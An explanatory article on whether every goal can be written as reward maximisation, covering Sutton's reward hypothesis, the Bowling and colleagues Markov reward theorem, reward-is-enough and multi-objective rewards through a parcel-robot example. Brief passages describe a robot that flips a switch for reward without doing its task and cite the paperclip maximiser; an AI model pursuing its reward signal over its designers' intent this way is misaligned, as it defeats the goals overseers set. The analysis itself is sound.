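# Goals and reward: can every goal be described as reward maximisation?

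## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a number it receives at each step, called the *reward*. The system tries actions, observes what follows, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run, without anyone showing it the correct behaviour. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon and Go, and robots to walk. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. For a robot in a maze, it is often −1 for each moment spent inside, so the fastest escape earns the highest total.

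In both cases, someone started with a goal and turned it into numbers. The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that any goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of future rewards. Much of the field takes this for granted. Whether it is true depends on what a goal is and what counts as turning one into reward, and neither is obvious.

A small example shows most of the difficulties. A robot in an office building has to bring a parcel to room 12 by noon, avoid the wet corridor, and then stop, which a human courier would understand without further explanation.

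### Rewards, returns and values

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Here the agent is the robot's control program, and the environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the building, the parcel, and the robot's own wheels and battery. At each step the program receives an observation (a camera image, a position, the time) and picks an action, such as driving forward, putting the parcel down or switching off. It then receives a reward along with the next observation. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation.

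The full sequence of observations and actions so far is the *history*, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. A reward could depend on the whole history, but most work in reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. A penalty for being in the wet corridor can be Markov, because it depends only on the robot's present position. A bonus for reaching room 12 without ever having entered the wet corridor depends on the robot's earlier route. If the latest observation shows only the door and the clock, no Markov reward can distinguish a robot that avoided the corridor from one that went through it and reached the same door at the same minute.

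The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot's designer sets the reward at −1 for each stretch of dry corridor, −5 for the wet stretch and 10 for handing over the parcel, and sets γ to 0.9. The dry route has three stretches and the wet route has only one.

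Dry route: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58

Wet route: −5 + 9 = 4

The dry route has the higher return, as it should, but only by a small margin. If the designer lowers the penalty for the wet corridor from 5 to 4, the shortcut scores 5 and becomes the better route. The discount factor can also determine whether the robot goes through the water. If the designer keeps the original rewards but lowers γ to 0.8, the shortcut scores 3 and the dry route 2.68.

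The designer can express the deadline by giving the reward of 10 only if the clock reads earlier than noon, and "then stop" by penalising driving after the delivery as well as before it. Without the penalty after delivery, a robot that parks itself would get the same return as one that circles the dry corridors until its battery dies.

The *value* of a state under a given policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. On the dry route, the value rises from 4.58 at the start to 6.2 after one stretch, 8 after two and 10 at the door, even though every reward along the way is −1. The expected return is an average weighted by probability. If a fire door at the end of the dry route is locked one day in four, and the robot then waits in front of it and never collects the 10, the value at the start falls to about 2.76, and the wet shortcut has the higher expected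 return.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed in one sentence that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well thought of as maximising the expected running total of a single number that the agent receives. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, dates the hypothesis to 2004. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, credit both Sutton in 2004 and the computer scientist Michael Littman in 2017, and the slides that Bowling and colleagues made for their paper show both names under the sentence. The sentence also appears in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto.

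The reward hypothesis requires the signal to be a scalar, or single number, so punctuality and dry wheels must be measured on the same scale. The quantity to maximise is the expected total, so a gamble's value is its average total reward. "Cumulative sum" could refer to several kinds of sum. Bowling and colleagues interpret it broadly by letting the discount factor vary from step to step, which covers plain totals, constant discounting and tasks that end and restart.

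"Received" can mean two things in their paper. With *subjective goals*, the agent observes the reward or can compute it from what it observes. With *objective goals*, an outside observer with a goal in mind provides the reward. A robot that reads the number on the door and gives itself a reward of 10 has a subjective goal. The goal is objective if an office manager watches the parcel arrive and sends the reward over the network, and the manager may have seen things the robot did not.

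The loosest phrase in the hypothesis is "well thought of". Read casually, it makes the hypothesis a piece of advice, which is hard to refute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) holds that the hypothesis began roughly as advice on how to organise thinking about goals, and that the field later treated it as a presupposition. The paper compares its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, the assumption that a certain class of simple machines captures everything we mean by computing. Neither claim is a theorem as it stands, because each ties an informal notion to a formal one. A proof of the reward hypothesis would first need a formal definition of a goal.

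The hypothesis carries more weight next to a definition of intelligence by one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an introduction for lay readers, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton gave nearly the same words as his own definition in a conversation of October 2021 on AIhub. Put the two together and something large follows. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and maximising reward covers all goals, then, as Bowling and colleagues point out, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence. (David Silver and others have since proposed a separate *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, on which one can understand the abilities of intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward.)

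The planning programs McCarthy described, however, start from facts about the world and "a statement of a goal", rather than a number, and work out a strategy that achieves the goal, in most cases a sequence of actions. In the logical approach to AI that he founded, the goal is a sentence in a mathematical language, and the program infers which actions are appropriate to it. To get from his definition to the claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient, one must assume that such a goal can also be described as maximising a number. That assumption is the reward hypothesis, and the argument is no stronger than the hypothesis.

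### Two uses of the word "goal"

The word "goal" has two ordinary uses. It can mean a *target state*, a condition of the world to bring about, which a sentence can describe, such as "the parcel is in room 12, it is not yet noon, and the robot is at rest". It can also mean a *success metric*, a number by which someone judges behaviour, as when a manager says that this year's goal is punctual deliveries and counts them.

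A target state sorts outcomes into successes and failures. It does not distinguish a parcel that arrives at five past twelve from one that spends the night in the lift, since both are failures. A metric can rank those two, but it has no built-in point at which the task is finished. A higher score is always better, and the robot stops only if stopping scores best. Turning a target into a metric therefore takes extra information. Somebody has to decide how bad lateness is, and whether a late dry delivery is better than a punctual wet one. The 10, the 5 and the 1 in the calculation above are decisions of this kind. The instruction rules out some values, because the dry route has to score higher, but it does not fix any of the three numbers.

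The same machine can have both kinds of goal. A designer trains a robot against a metric, and the trained robot then works towards some state of the building. If the training went well, that is the state the designer intended.

Two more terms come from decision theory. A *preference relation* is a ranking that specifies which of two outcomes, or of two gambles over outcomes, is at least as good. Suppose the manager ranks a dry, punctual delivery above a wet, punctual one, and both above a late one. Gambles show how strong these preferences are. The manager would rather have a guaranteed wet, punctual delivery than a coin flip between a dry, punctual one and a late one. A *utility function* assigns each outcome or history a number so that better gambles have higher expected numbers. Utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the dry, wet and late deliveries fit the manager's preferences, because the coin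 flip averages 0.5, which is less than 0.8.

A utility is a number assigned to a whole history, while a reward is assigned to a single step of it. The two are easy to confuse because higher is better for both. A value is an expectation about the future under a particular policy. These numbers need not be the goal itself, which is whatever the person had in mind before anyone wrote numbers down.

To make the claim exact enough to test, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over histories and gambles over histories. They leave the environment out of the definition, so if a burst pipe closes the dry route, the manager's goal stays the same and only the histories the robot can bring about change. This definition is sensible, but others are possible. Abel and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, remark that preferences are only one more language for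 describing goals. Testing whether preferences translate into reward therefore doesn't settle whether every goal translates into preferences.

The everyday sense of "reward" causes a different confusion, because it suggests pleasure. A reward of −1 is a number in a calculation and causes no pain. In Taha's account of the discussion with Haas, pleasure and pain are biological signals of reward and value, but even in people they can diverge from what they signal, as when an athlete trains through pain for a later achievement. Sutton and Haas did not agree on how closely pleasure and pain are connected to reward and value.

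### What it means for a goal to translate into reward

Suppose someone claims that the parcel robot's goal "is really just" reward maximisation. The claim could mean four different things.

The claim could mean that reward *ranks* behaviour as the goal does. In that case, rewards and discount factors exist under which one policy's return is at least as high as another's exactly when the policy ranks higher or equal under the goal. Bowling and colleagues define "well thought of" this way, and they prove that a Markov reward of this sort exists exactly when the preferences satisfy a short list of rationality axioms. This meaning requires only that the numbers exist, not that anyone knows them or that the robot contains them.

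The claim could also mean that someone can *supply* the reward to a learner. A learner needs actual numbers from a person or a sensor while it is learning. A penalty for driving on wet floor is well defined, but the robot will not learn from it if it has no moisture sensor and nobody is watching the corridor.

A more psychological reading is that the agent *stores* its goal as reward, meaning that some quantity inside it plays the part of reward when it decides what to do. Many machines behave well without such a quantity. For example, a programmer could write the robot a fixed list of directions: left, straight on, left, put the parcel down, switch off. In a building where nothing unexpected happens, this policy earns the highest return available, yet the list contains no rewards. Sutton has defended a way of ascribing goals that does not depend on the machinery. According to Matuschak's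 *Rich Sutton*, a note on Sutton's 2016 essay about the definition of intelligence, Sutton adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that standard, the robot with the list may well have a goal, and an observer may describe that goal as reward without implying anything about the robot's machinery.

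Finally, the claim could mean that the agent *wants* reward, so that its behaviour aims at receiving reward and it delivers the parcel only as a means. This is easy to confuse with storing reward, but a hypothetical switch shows the difference. Flipping the switch sends the robot's program a reward of 1,000 and moves no parcel. One robot plans by imagining possible futures and scoring each with a stored formula that gives 10 points for a parcel in room 12. It has no reason to flip the switch, because a future with a flipped switch and no delivered parcel scores no points. A second robot plans by predicting how much reward its program will receive, so it flips the switch. Both robots store reward in some form, but only the second wants reward itself.

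Showing that one of these claims is true does not settle the others. Without the moisture sensor, there is still a reward that ranks the routes correctly, but nobody can supply it. The machine that follows a list of directions behaves in the way a reward ranks first, but it stores no reward. A robot can also want only reward when that reward ranks the routes wrongly. If the designer sets the penalty for the wet corridor at 4 instead of 5, such a robot will take the wet shortcut every time, because the reward misstates the manager's goal.

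Writers switch between the four meanings without saying so, often within a few lines. Taha quotes Sutton's sentence accurately and then explains that all of an artificial agent's actions are "driven by the goal" of choosing whatever maximises reward. Sutton's sentence is about how to think of goals, so Taha's claim about what drives the agent would need separate evidence. Bowling and colleagues are more careful when they suggest that a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected cumulative reward "at least implicitly". A machine can maximise something implicitly without containing any representation of it, as the robot with the list of directions does.

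## The argument that reward is the most general usable description of a goal

The case for reward rests on more than the existence of suitable numbers. Its defenders also hold that a machine can learn from those numbers, and that no other way of describing a goal is both as broad and as practical. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A goal ranks outcomes.
2. Numbers can express any consistent ranking.
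3. Those numbers can reach the agent step by step, while it acts.
4. A learning algorithm can maximise them without anyone telling it how.

If all four are true, anyone with a goal can express it as a reward for a machine, and the machine can learn on its own to achieve it.

The claim that a goal ranks outcomes seems the safest part of the argument. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that without a goal there is no better or worse. Bowling and colleagues go further and define a goal as a ranking of outcomes. Even an instruction to get a parcel to room 12 by noon ranks outcomes, though only as success or failure.

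Bowling and colleagues also give the main defence of the claim about numbers, with their theorem on when a Markov reward exists. The claim needs the word "consistent" because the theorem covers only rankings that obey its axioms. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), written by four researchers then at DeepMind, including Sutton, makes a weaker claim. It says that rewards can represent "a wide variety of goals", including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes for or against risk. It says the reward hypothesis "speculates" that reward can represent every goal.

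They do defend delivering reward step by step. In their account, the environment emits a single number at every step that measures progress towards the goal. Where no sensor can measure progress, a person can, by clicking a thumbs-up, filling in a questionnaire or making a remark in ordinary language. This suits goals that people recognise when they see them but cannot define in advance. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a later preprint by Silver and Sutton, which claims that there will be "no shortage of grounded signals" for reward once agents have rich connections to the world. But even a large number of signals may not include one that measures a particular goal. For example, an office's thermometer, clock and door sensors will not detect a wet floor.

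In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Stephen José Hanson, who has a background in animal behaviour, asked Sutton whether a furnace that keeps a room warm also maximises reward. Sutton replied that such a system drives an error to zero and has instructions, whereas a maximiser has to work out what to do. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, as evidence that machines can work this out. Its reward in Go was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned all of them from this one reward signal, found new openings, and played safe when it was ahead.

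AlphaZero strongly supports the premise about learning but only weakly supports the rest of the argument, because the rules of Go already define a win, so nobody had to translate a vague human aim into numbers. Even on learning, Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they grant that environments can be constructed in which learning fails.

### Why a number at every step is convenient

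A return has a property that a score for a whole history may lack. Everything after the first step is itself a return, discounted once:

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The value of a state under a fixed policy therefore satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here s is the present state, r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and E stands for the average over what might happen, weighted by probability. For an agent that always takes the best action a, the equation becomes:

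v*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γv*(s′)]

Each use of the equation to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it is called a *backup*. Take the parcel robot again, with the fire door locked one day in four. The robot is about to drive the last stretch of the dry route, which costs 1. Beyond that stretch the value is 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked. With γ at 0.9, the backup is:

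v = −1 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0) = 5.75

The value was 8 when the door was always open. One stretch earlier, the same calculation gives −1 + 0.9 × 5.75, or about 4.18, and a third backup gives 2.76 at the start. The wet shortcut is worth 4, so it now gives the maximum in the second equation.

The saving is larger on longer trips. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions in a row, with two corridors leading from each junction to the next. There are 2²⁰ possible routes, just over a million. Working backwards from the end, the robot needs two calculations per junction, or 40 in total. This works because the reward is Markov. If the reward depended on the earlier route, the value at each junction would too, and 40 calculations would not be enough.

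A learner doesn't know in advance how often the door is locked. In *temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton invented, the agent uses what has just happened in place of the average. It moves its stored value, v(s), part of the way towards a new figure, r + γv(s′). Suppose the robot has stored 8 for the last stretch and moves a tenth of the way each time. When it finds the door locked, the new figure is −1, which is 9 lower than expected, so the stored value falls to 7.1. If the door is open the next day, the new figure is 8 and the stored value rises to 7.19. After many days it hovers around 5.75.

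Sutton illustrated the same process to Patel with the example of a chess player who captures a piece. The capture raises the player's predicted chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the move at once, although the game is far from over. Sutton thinks a founder who works for ten years towards selling a company also learns this way, because each sign of progress makes the founder expect a better outcome.

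This explains how AlphaZero could learn from a reward that stays at 0 for a whole game, even though Silver and colleagues say that an agent with a very long or endless stream of experience cannot learn without intermediate feedback. The designer supplies the result, and the learner learns to predict it during the game. The learner needs experience to make those predictions. A Go program can play millions of games against itself to learn which positions are promising, but a founder may get two or three attempts in a lifetime and so has to learn most of what they know about promising companies in other ways.

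### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues build on this idea to make a different claim, the *reward-is-enough hypothesis*. They propose that we can understand every ability we associate with intelligence, from perception to language, as a means of getting more reward.

Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is the absence of hunger. To keep hunger down over its lifetime, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this one reward. A second example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who looks in now and then. The robot needs language to predict a mess from what people are saying, and social skill to persuade young children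 to make less mess.

This view is attractive because it explains why an ability exists and how it fits with the others. A researcher who studies perception alone might train a program to tell crocodiles from logs and count its errors. The harm an error does to an animal depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming and on what it would do next. A single reward accounts for all of this, while separate objectives for perception and movement don't specify how to combine the two.

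The two hypotheses are easy to confuse, and Silver and colleagues warn against this in a footnote. The reward hypothesis is that every goal has some reward that fits it, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is that many abilities follow from maximising one reward in a rich environment. Either could be true without the other. If some goal could not be expressed by any reward, the squirrel would still need a memory to find its nuts. Every goal might still have a matching reward even if hunger were not enough to explain how squirrels deceive one another.

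Silver and colleagues also claim that abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly. Their most extreme case is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, it may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company. They distinguish this claim from the easier one that, in principle, some reward will induce any given behaviour. For example, a designer could get perception out of an agent by rewarding it for every object it names correctly. The easier claim is so permissive that it may explain nothing.

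The pebble collector makes the hypothesis more striking but less useful as support for the idea that reward can describe goals. If rewards for pebbles and for clean kitchens both lead to planning and persuasion, then an agent's planning and persuasion are little evidence that its reward captured what anybody wanted. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources.

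Hanson also thought an account of intelligence should explain how an agent builds internal models of the world, and he found little about this in the paper. Sutton answered in AIhub that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent needs a model to get reward, so the reward drives the creation of the model. This claim is more modest than the paper's title suggests, and it leaves open how hard the model is to build and what besides reward the agent learns it from.

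Silver and colleagues also ask what besides reward could be enough for intelligence. This is the closest they come to arguing that reward is the most general option. Prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Learning from human examples largely confines an agent to what people already do. Similarly, they say that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Minimising surprise, which some neuroscientists propose as the brain's overall objective, may produce several abilities, but in their view nobody could direct it at a wide range of goals.

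### Sutton on language models

Sutton's doubts about prediction were central to his 2025 interview, where he applied them to large language models. These models first learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Sutton quoted McCarthy's definition of intelligence and claimed that language models have no goals. Patel answered that they have one, next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this is not a goal because it "doesn't change the world". The model's predictions have no influence on the tokens that arrive.

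His second reason concerns feedback. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test its beliefs about which actions are right. He argued that a language model in conversation gets no feedback on whether its response was the right one. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called having a goal a central part of the mind and put language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also praised language models as an amazing scientific breakthrough.

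Next-token prediction can be described as reward maximisation. The reward at each position in a text is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training on text maximises the average of this reward. Patel made a similar point when he compared prediction to reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Sutton therefore has to hold that maximising a number is not enough for having a goal, and that the agent's actions must also affect what happens. This is consistent with the reward hypothesis that every goal corresponds to a reward, because the hypothesis leaves open whether maximising a reward always amounts to having a goal.

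The most direct reply is that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. After training a model on text, they reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Patel cited a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and so appears to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton conceded much of this, saying that in mathematics the models can have the goal of finding a proof, and "they are in some way given that goal". He said mathematics was an exception because it is more like planning with known rules than like learning how the physical world behaves.

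After that concession, his denial applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. He still objects that language models stop learning from consequences once training ends. That may be a serious limitation, but it is a poor test of whether a system has goals, since a chess program that stopped learning last year still plays to win. Sutton's earlier standard, which he took from Dennett, also counts against him. By that standard, whether a system has a goal depends on whether treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. Patel described models that notice their approach to a mathematical problem is wrong and start again with another. That behaviour is hard to understand without supposing that the model is trying to solve the problem.

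Another reply is that a system may set goals for itself. A student can decide to understand a subject well enough to explain it and answer questions on it. Nobody hands out a reward, and success changes little outside the student's head, but an examiner could test whether the student has succeeded. A language model might similarly set itself a goal during a longer task. Sutton can account for some of this, since he thinks an agent's reward should include a part for its growing understanding of its environment. But when an agent invents a goal, any score for it comes afterwards, so a reward can still describe the goal but isn't where the goal came from.

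Patel's follow-up, *thoughts on sutton*, questions the sharp contrast between learning by imitation and reinforcement learning. He considers the two continuous and thinks a model of how people behave gives an agent a useful starting point for learning how the world behaves. If he is right, much of the disagreement is about how best to begin training, which doesn't affect the argument for reward.

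### One number or several

A more damaging objection to the word "most" comes from reinforcement learning researchers who accept reward but reject the idea that it must be a single number. Silver and colleagues had treated learning with several objectives as a special case, and argued that a solution to the general problem would also solve the special ones. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case. A *vector reward* is a list of one or more numbers, one for each objective, so a single reward is a list of length one. A method that works for lists of any length therefore also works for a single reward, but not the other way round.

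The parcel robot shows what the single number leaves out. These are the discounted totals for the two routes with the fire door open, divided by what each part is for:

| Route | Delivery | Driving | Wet floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7.29 | −2.71 | 0 | 4.58 |
| Wet | 9 | 0 | −5 | 4 |

Suppose the manager decides that the wet floor matters only four-fifths as much as before. A robot that has stored the separate columns can reduce the water penalty from 5 to 4, find that the shortcut now scores 5 instead of 4, and change its route at once. If it has stored only the totals, it can't tell how much the water affected the shortcut's score, so it has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility one of the main advantages of vectors, because an agent can follow its present goal while also learning about goals it may have later.

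The vector alone doesn't determine which route the robot should take, because the wet route is better for delivery and driving and the dry route is better for the floor. The robot also needs a rule for comparing the two lists, and that rule is as much a part of the goal as the numbers. If the rule multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds the results, a designer can do that sum at every step and send the robot one number, so a single reward can express the same goal. The vector form is strictly more general only with another kind of rule, such as one that gives dry wheels absolute priority over speed, which a single number may be unable to express.

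Vamplew and colleagues are right that vector reward is more general than scalar reward, but by the same argument, a direct ranking of histories and of gambles over histories is more general still. Any vector reward, together with any rule for comparing totals, produces such a ranking. In practice, nobody could write down a direct ranking, because even with only ten possible observations and four actions at each step, there are about 10³² histories of 20 steps. Reward is therefore not the most general description of a goal, though it may still be the most general one that a machine can use.

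The single number helps the learning algorithm because the Bellman equation for the best action needs a maximum, and two lists have no maximum when each is better in some respect. The robot would have to keep both lists and carry them back to the previous junction, where each might combine with two more. Over the 20 junctions, it could in the worst case have to keep a list for every one of the million routes. Vamplew and colleagues accept extra computation of this kind. They propose that a system compute in advance a set of policies that covers all possible weightings of the objectives, follow the policy that suits the current weighting, and let an overseer review the results and adjust the choice.

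When people have to supply the reward, however, Vamplew and colleagues contend that several rewards are typically easier to specify than one number that captures everything of interest. The robot's designer can base one reward on a moisture sensor and another on a clock without first deciding how many minutes a wet wheel is worth. They also observe that interpreting a squirrel as a maximiser of survival does not help anyone build a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

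An agent might avoid the problem by developing several internal rewards from one external reward, much as evolution, which selects only for reproductive success, produced animals that feel both hunger and pain. Vamplew and colleagues grant that this is possible. But the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and they think it more practical for designers to build in the separate rewards from the start.

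## Conditions under which a goal can be written as a reward function

Whether numbers can express any consistent ranking depends on what "consistent" means. Bowling and colleagues define it with five axioms, or conditions on preferences. Four come from 1940s economics, and the fifth is new.

### Goals, policies and sums

Bowling and colleagues rank only gambles over histories of finite length. Many agents have no fixed stopping time, so a policy produces a sequence of gambles, one over the possible histories of 10 steps, another over those of 11 steps, and so on. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onward, its gamble is always at least as good. A robot that spends its first morning mapping the building falls behind one that starts delivering at once, but it ranks higher if it eventually overtakes the other robot and stays ahead.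 In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho call this a natural way to compare policies, but only one of several.

The rule sometimes cannot rank two policies. For example, if their running totals alternate forever, one as 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other as 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead. This does not affect the comparison between goals and rewards, because Bowling and colleagues apply the same rule to both.

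The total reward after n steps is:

V = E[r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …]

The discount factor at each step depends on the observation and action at that step. Setting every factor to 1 also covers goals about long-run averages. The total for a robot that averages three deliveries an hour will eventually stay above the total for one that averages two, even though both totals grow without limit. A factor of 0 at the end of a task excludes all later rewards.

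### Four axioms and a utility function

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the four older axioms. Below, A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. A diner with complete preferences can compare any two dishes on the menu. She may like the soup and the salad equally, but she must have a view about how they compare.

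*Transitivity* requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, must like the train at least as much as driving. Bowling and colleagues find this condition straightforward because they think no coherent goal can involve cyclic preferences.

The *independence* axiom requires that A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate this with two coins that have the same weighting. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, however small the chance of heads. They defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and is hiding the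 result. If it landed on tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed on heads, the apple coin is better. Some attitudes to risk nevertheless violate independence.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Suppose a driver prefers parking free to paying £5, and paying £5 to getting a fine. There must then be some risk of a fine at which parking without paying is exactly as good as paying. If a goal makes an outcome unacceptable at any probability, there is no such break-even point.

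The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if a utility function u exists with two properties. First, A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Second, the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities. The function is unique except that one may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

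Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct the function by assigning a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and the break-even probability to each outcome in between. The office manager's utility of 0.8 for a wet, punctual delivery can come from this procedure. It means the manager is indifferent between that delivery and a gamble with an 80% chance of a dry, punctual one and a 20% chance of a late one. The manager's ranking of the three deliveries is not enough to determine the 0.8.

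### A reward that depends on the whole history

These four axioms are already enough to produce a reward of a kind. Let ε be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let h·t be the history h followed by the step t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the first one, two and three steps of a history, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole:

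[u(h₁) − 0] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃)

Maximising expected total reward is then the same as maximising expected utility. On this reading, the reward hypothesis holds trivially for any goal that satisfies the four axioms.

The difficulty is that the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. Sometimes this requires little memory. If the parcel robot earns a bonus for avoiding the wet corridor, it only has to remember whether it has been there. But if a security robot must never patrol a building by the same route twice, the reward for tonight's route depends on the routes of all previous nights, so the record it needs keeps growing. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory, or an outside observer, may be unable to compute such a reward.

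### The fifth axiom

*Temporal γ-indifference* removes the need for this memory. The idea is that adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a fixed factor, γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so Bowling and colleagues turn the equation into a statement about gambles. They move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), which turns the coefficients into probabilities. The axiom requires that for every step t and all gambles A and B:

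[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

Here γ is a function that assigns each step a number from 0 to 1. The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, because both gambles are then fair coin flips. Suppose t is a wait for the lift, A is a good delivery and B is a bad one. In one gamble, the robot waits only before the good delivery, and in the other, only before the bad one. The axiom requires indifference between the two gambles, however much better A is than B.

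The formula for rewards follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, and define r(t) as u(t), the utility of a history that contains only the step t. Since the empty history has a utility of 0, the equation becomes:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the recursion for returns, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. The reward is Markov because it depends only on the current step.

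Suppose there are two possible steps, a and b, with r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0 and γ = 0.9 for both. Then:

u(ab) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

u(ba) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

To check the axiom with t = b, let A be the single step a and let B be the empty history. The probabilities are 1/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 53% and 47%. One gamble gives ba with a probability of 53% and nothing otherwise. The other gives b with a probability of 53% and a otherwise. Their utilities are equal:

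(1/1.9) × 0.9 + (0.9/1.9) × 0 = 0.474

(1/1.9) × 0 + (0.9/1.9) × 1 = 0.474

Now suppose a is lunch and b is a steep climb. A hiker is indifferent between the climb alone and doing nothing, but enjoys lunch more after climbing, so u(ba) is 1.2. The factor γ(b) would have to be 1.2, which is outside the permitted range. The axiom also fails if a step reverses the ranking of what comes after it, or shrinks some differences in utility more than others. Goals that depend on the past can violate the axiom in these ways.

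### The theorem on Markov rewards

The main result of Bowling and colleagues, the *Markov reward theorem*, is as follows. A preference relation on gambles over finite histories satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there exist a utility function u, a reward function r that assigns each step a real number, and a discount function γ that assigns each step a number from 0 to 1, such that:

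- u(ε) = 0, and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h;
- A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
- the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its histories.

The reward function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, and γ is the function for which the fifth axiom holds.

The derivation above proves that the axioms guarantee a Markov reward. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Equating this expression for two different histories and rearranging gives the fifth axiom.

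Doubling every reward therefore leaves the goal unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward may change it. In the example, b was as good as doing nothing, and an extra 1 would make it better. The goal also determines the discount factor, so a designer cannot choose it for convenience. The parcel robot's designer in effect gave it a different goal by lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8, which led it to take the wet shortcut.

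Bowling and colleagues also outline an algorithm for finding the rewards. A person ranks all the single steps, along with each step repeated twice, and the algorithm uses break-even gambles to place them on a scale. With ten observations and four actions, there are only about 80 items to rank. In the example, a repeated twice has a utility of 1.9, which is 1 + γ(a) × 1, so γ(a) must be 0.9. Repeating b does not reveal γ(b), because bb has a utility of 0 whatever γ(b) is. Finding γ(b) requires asking about a mixed history such as ba.

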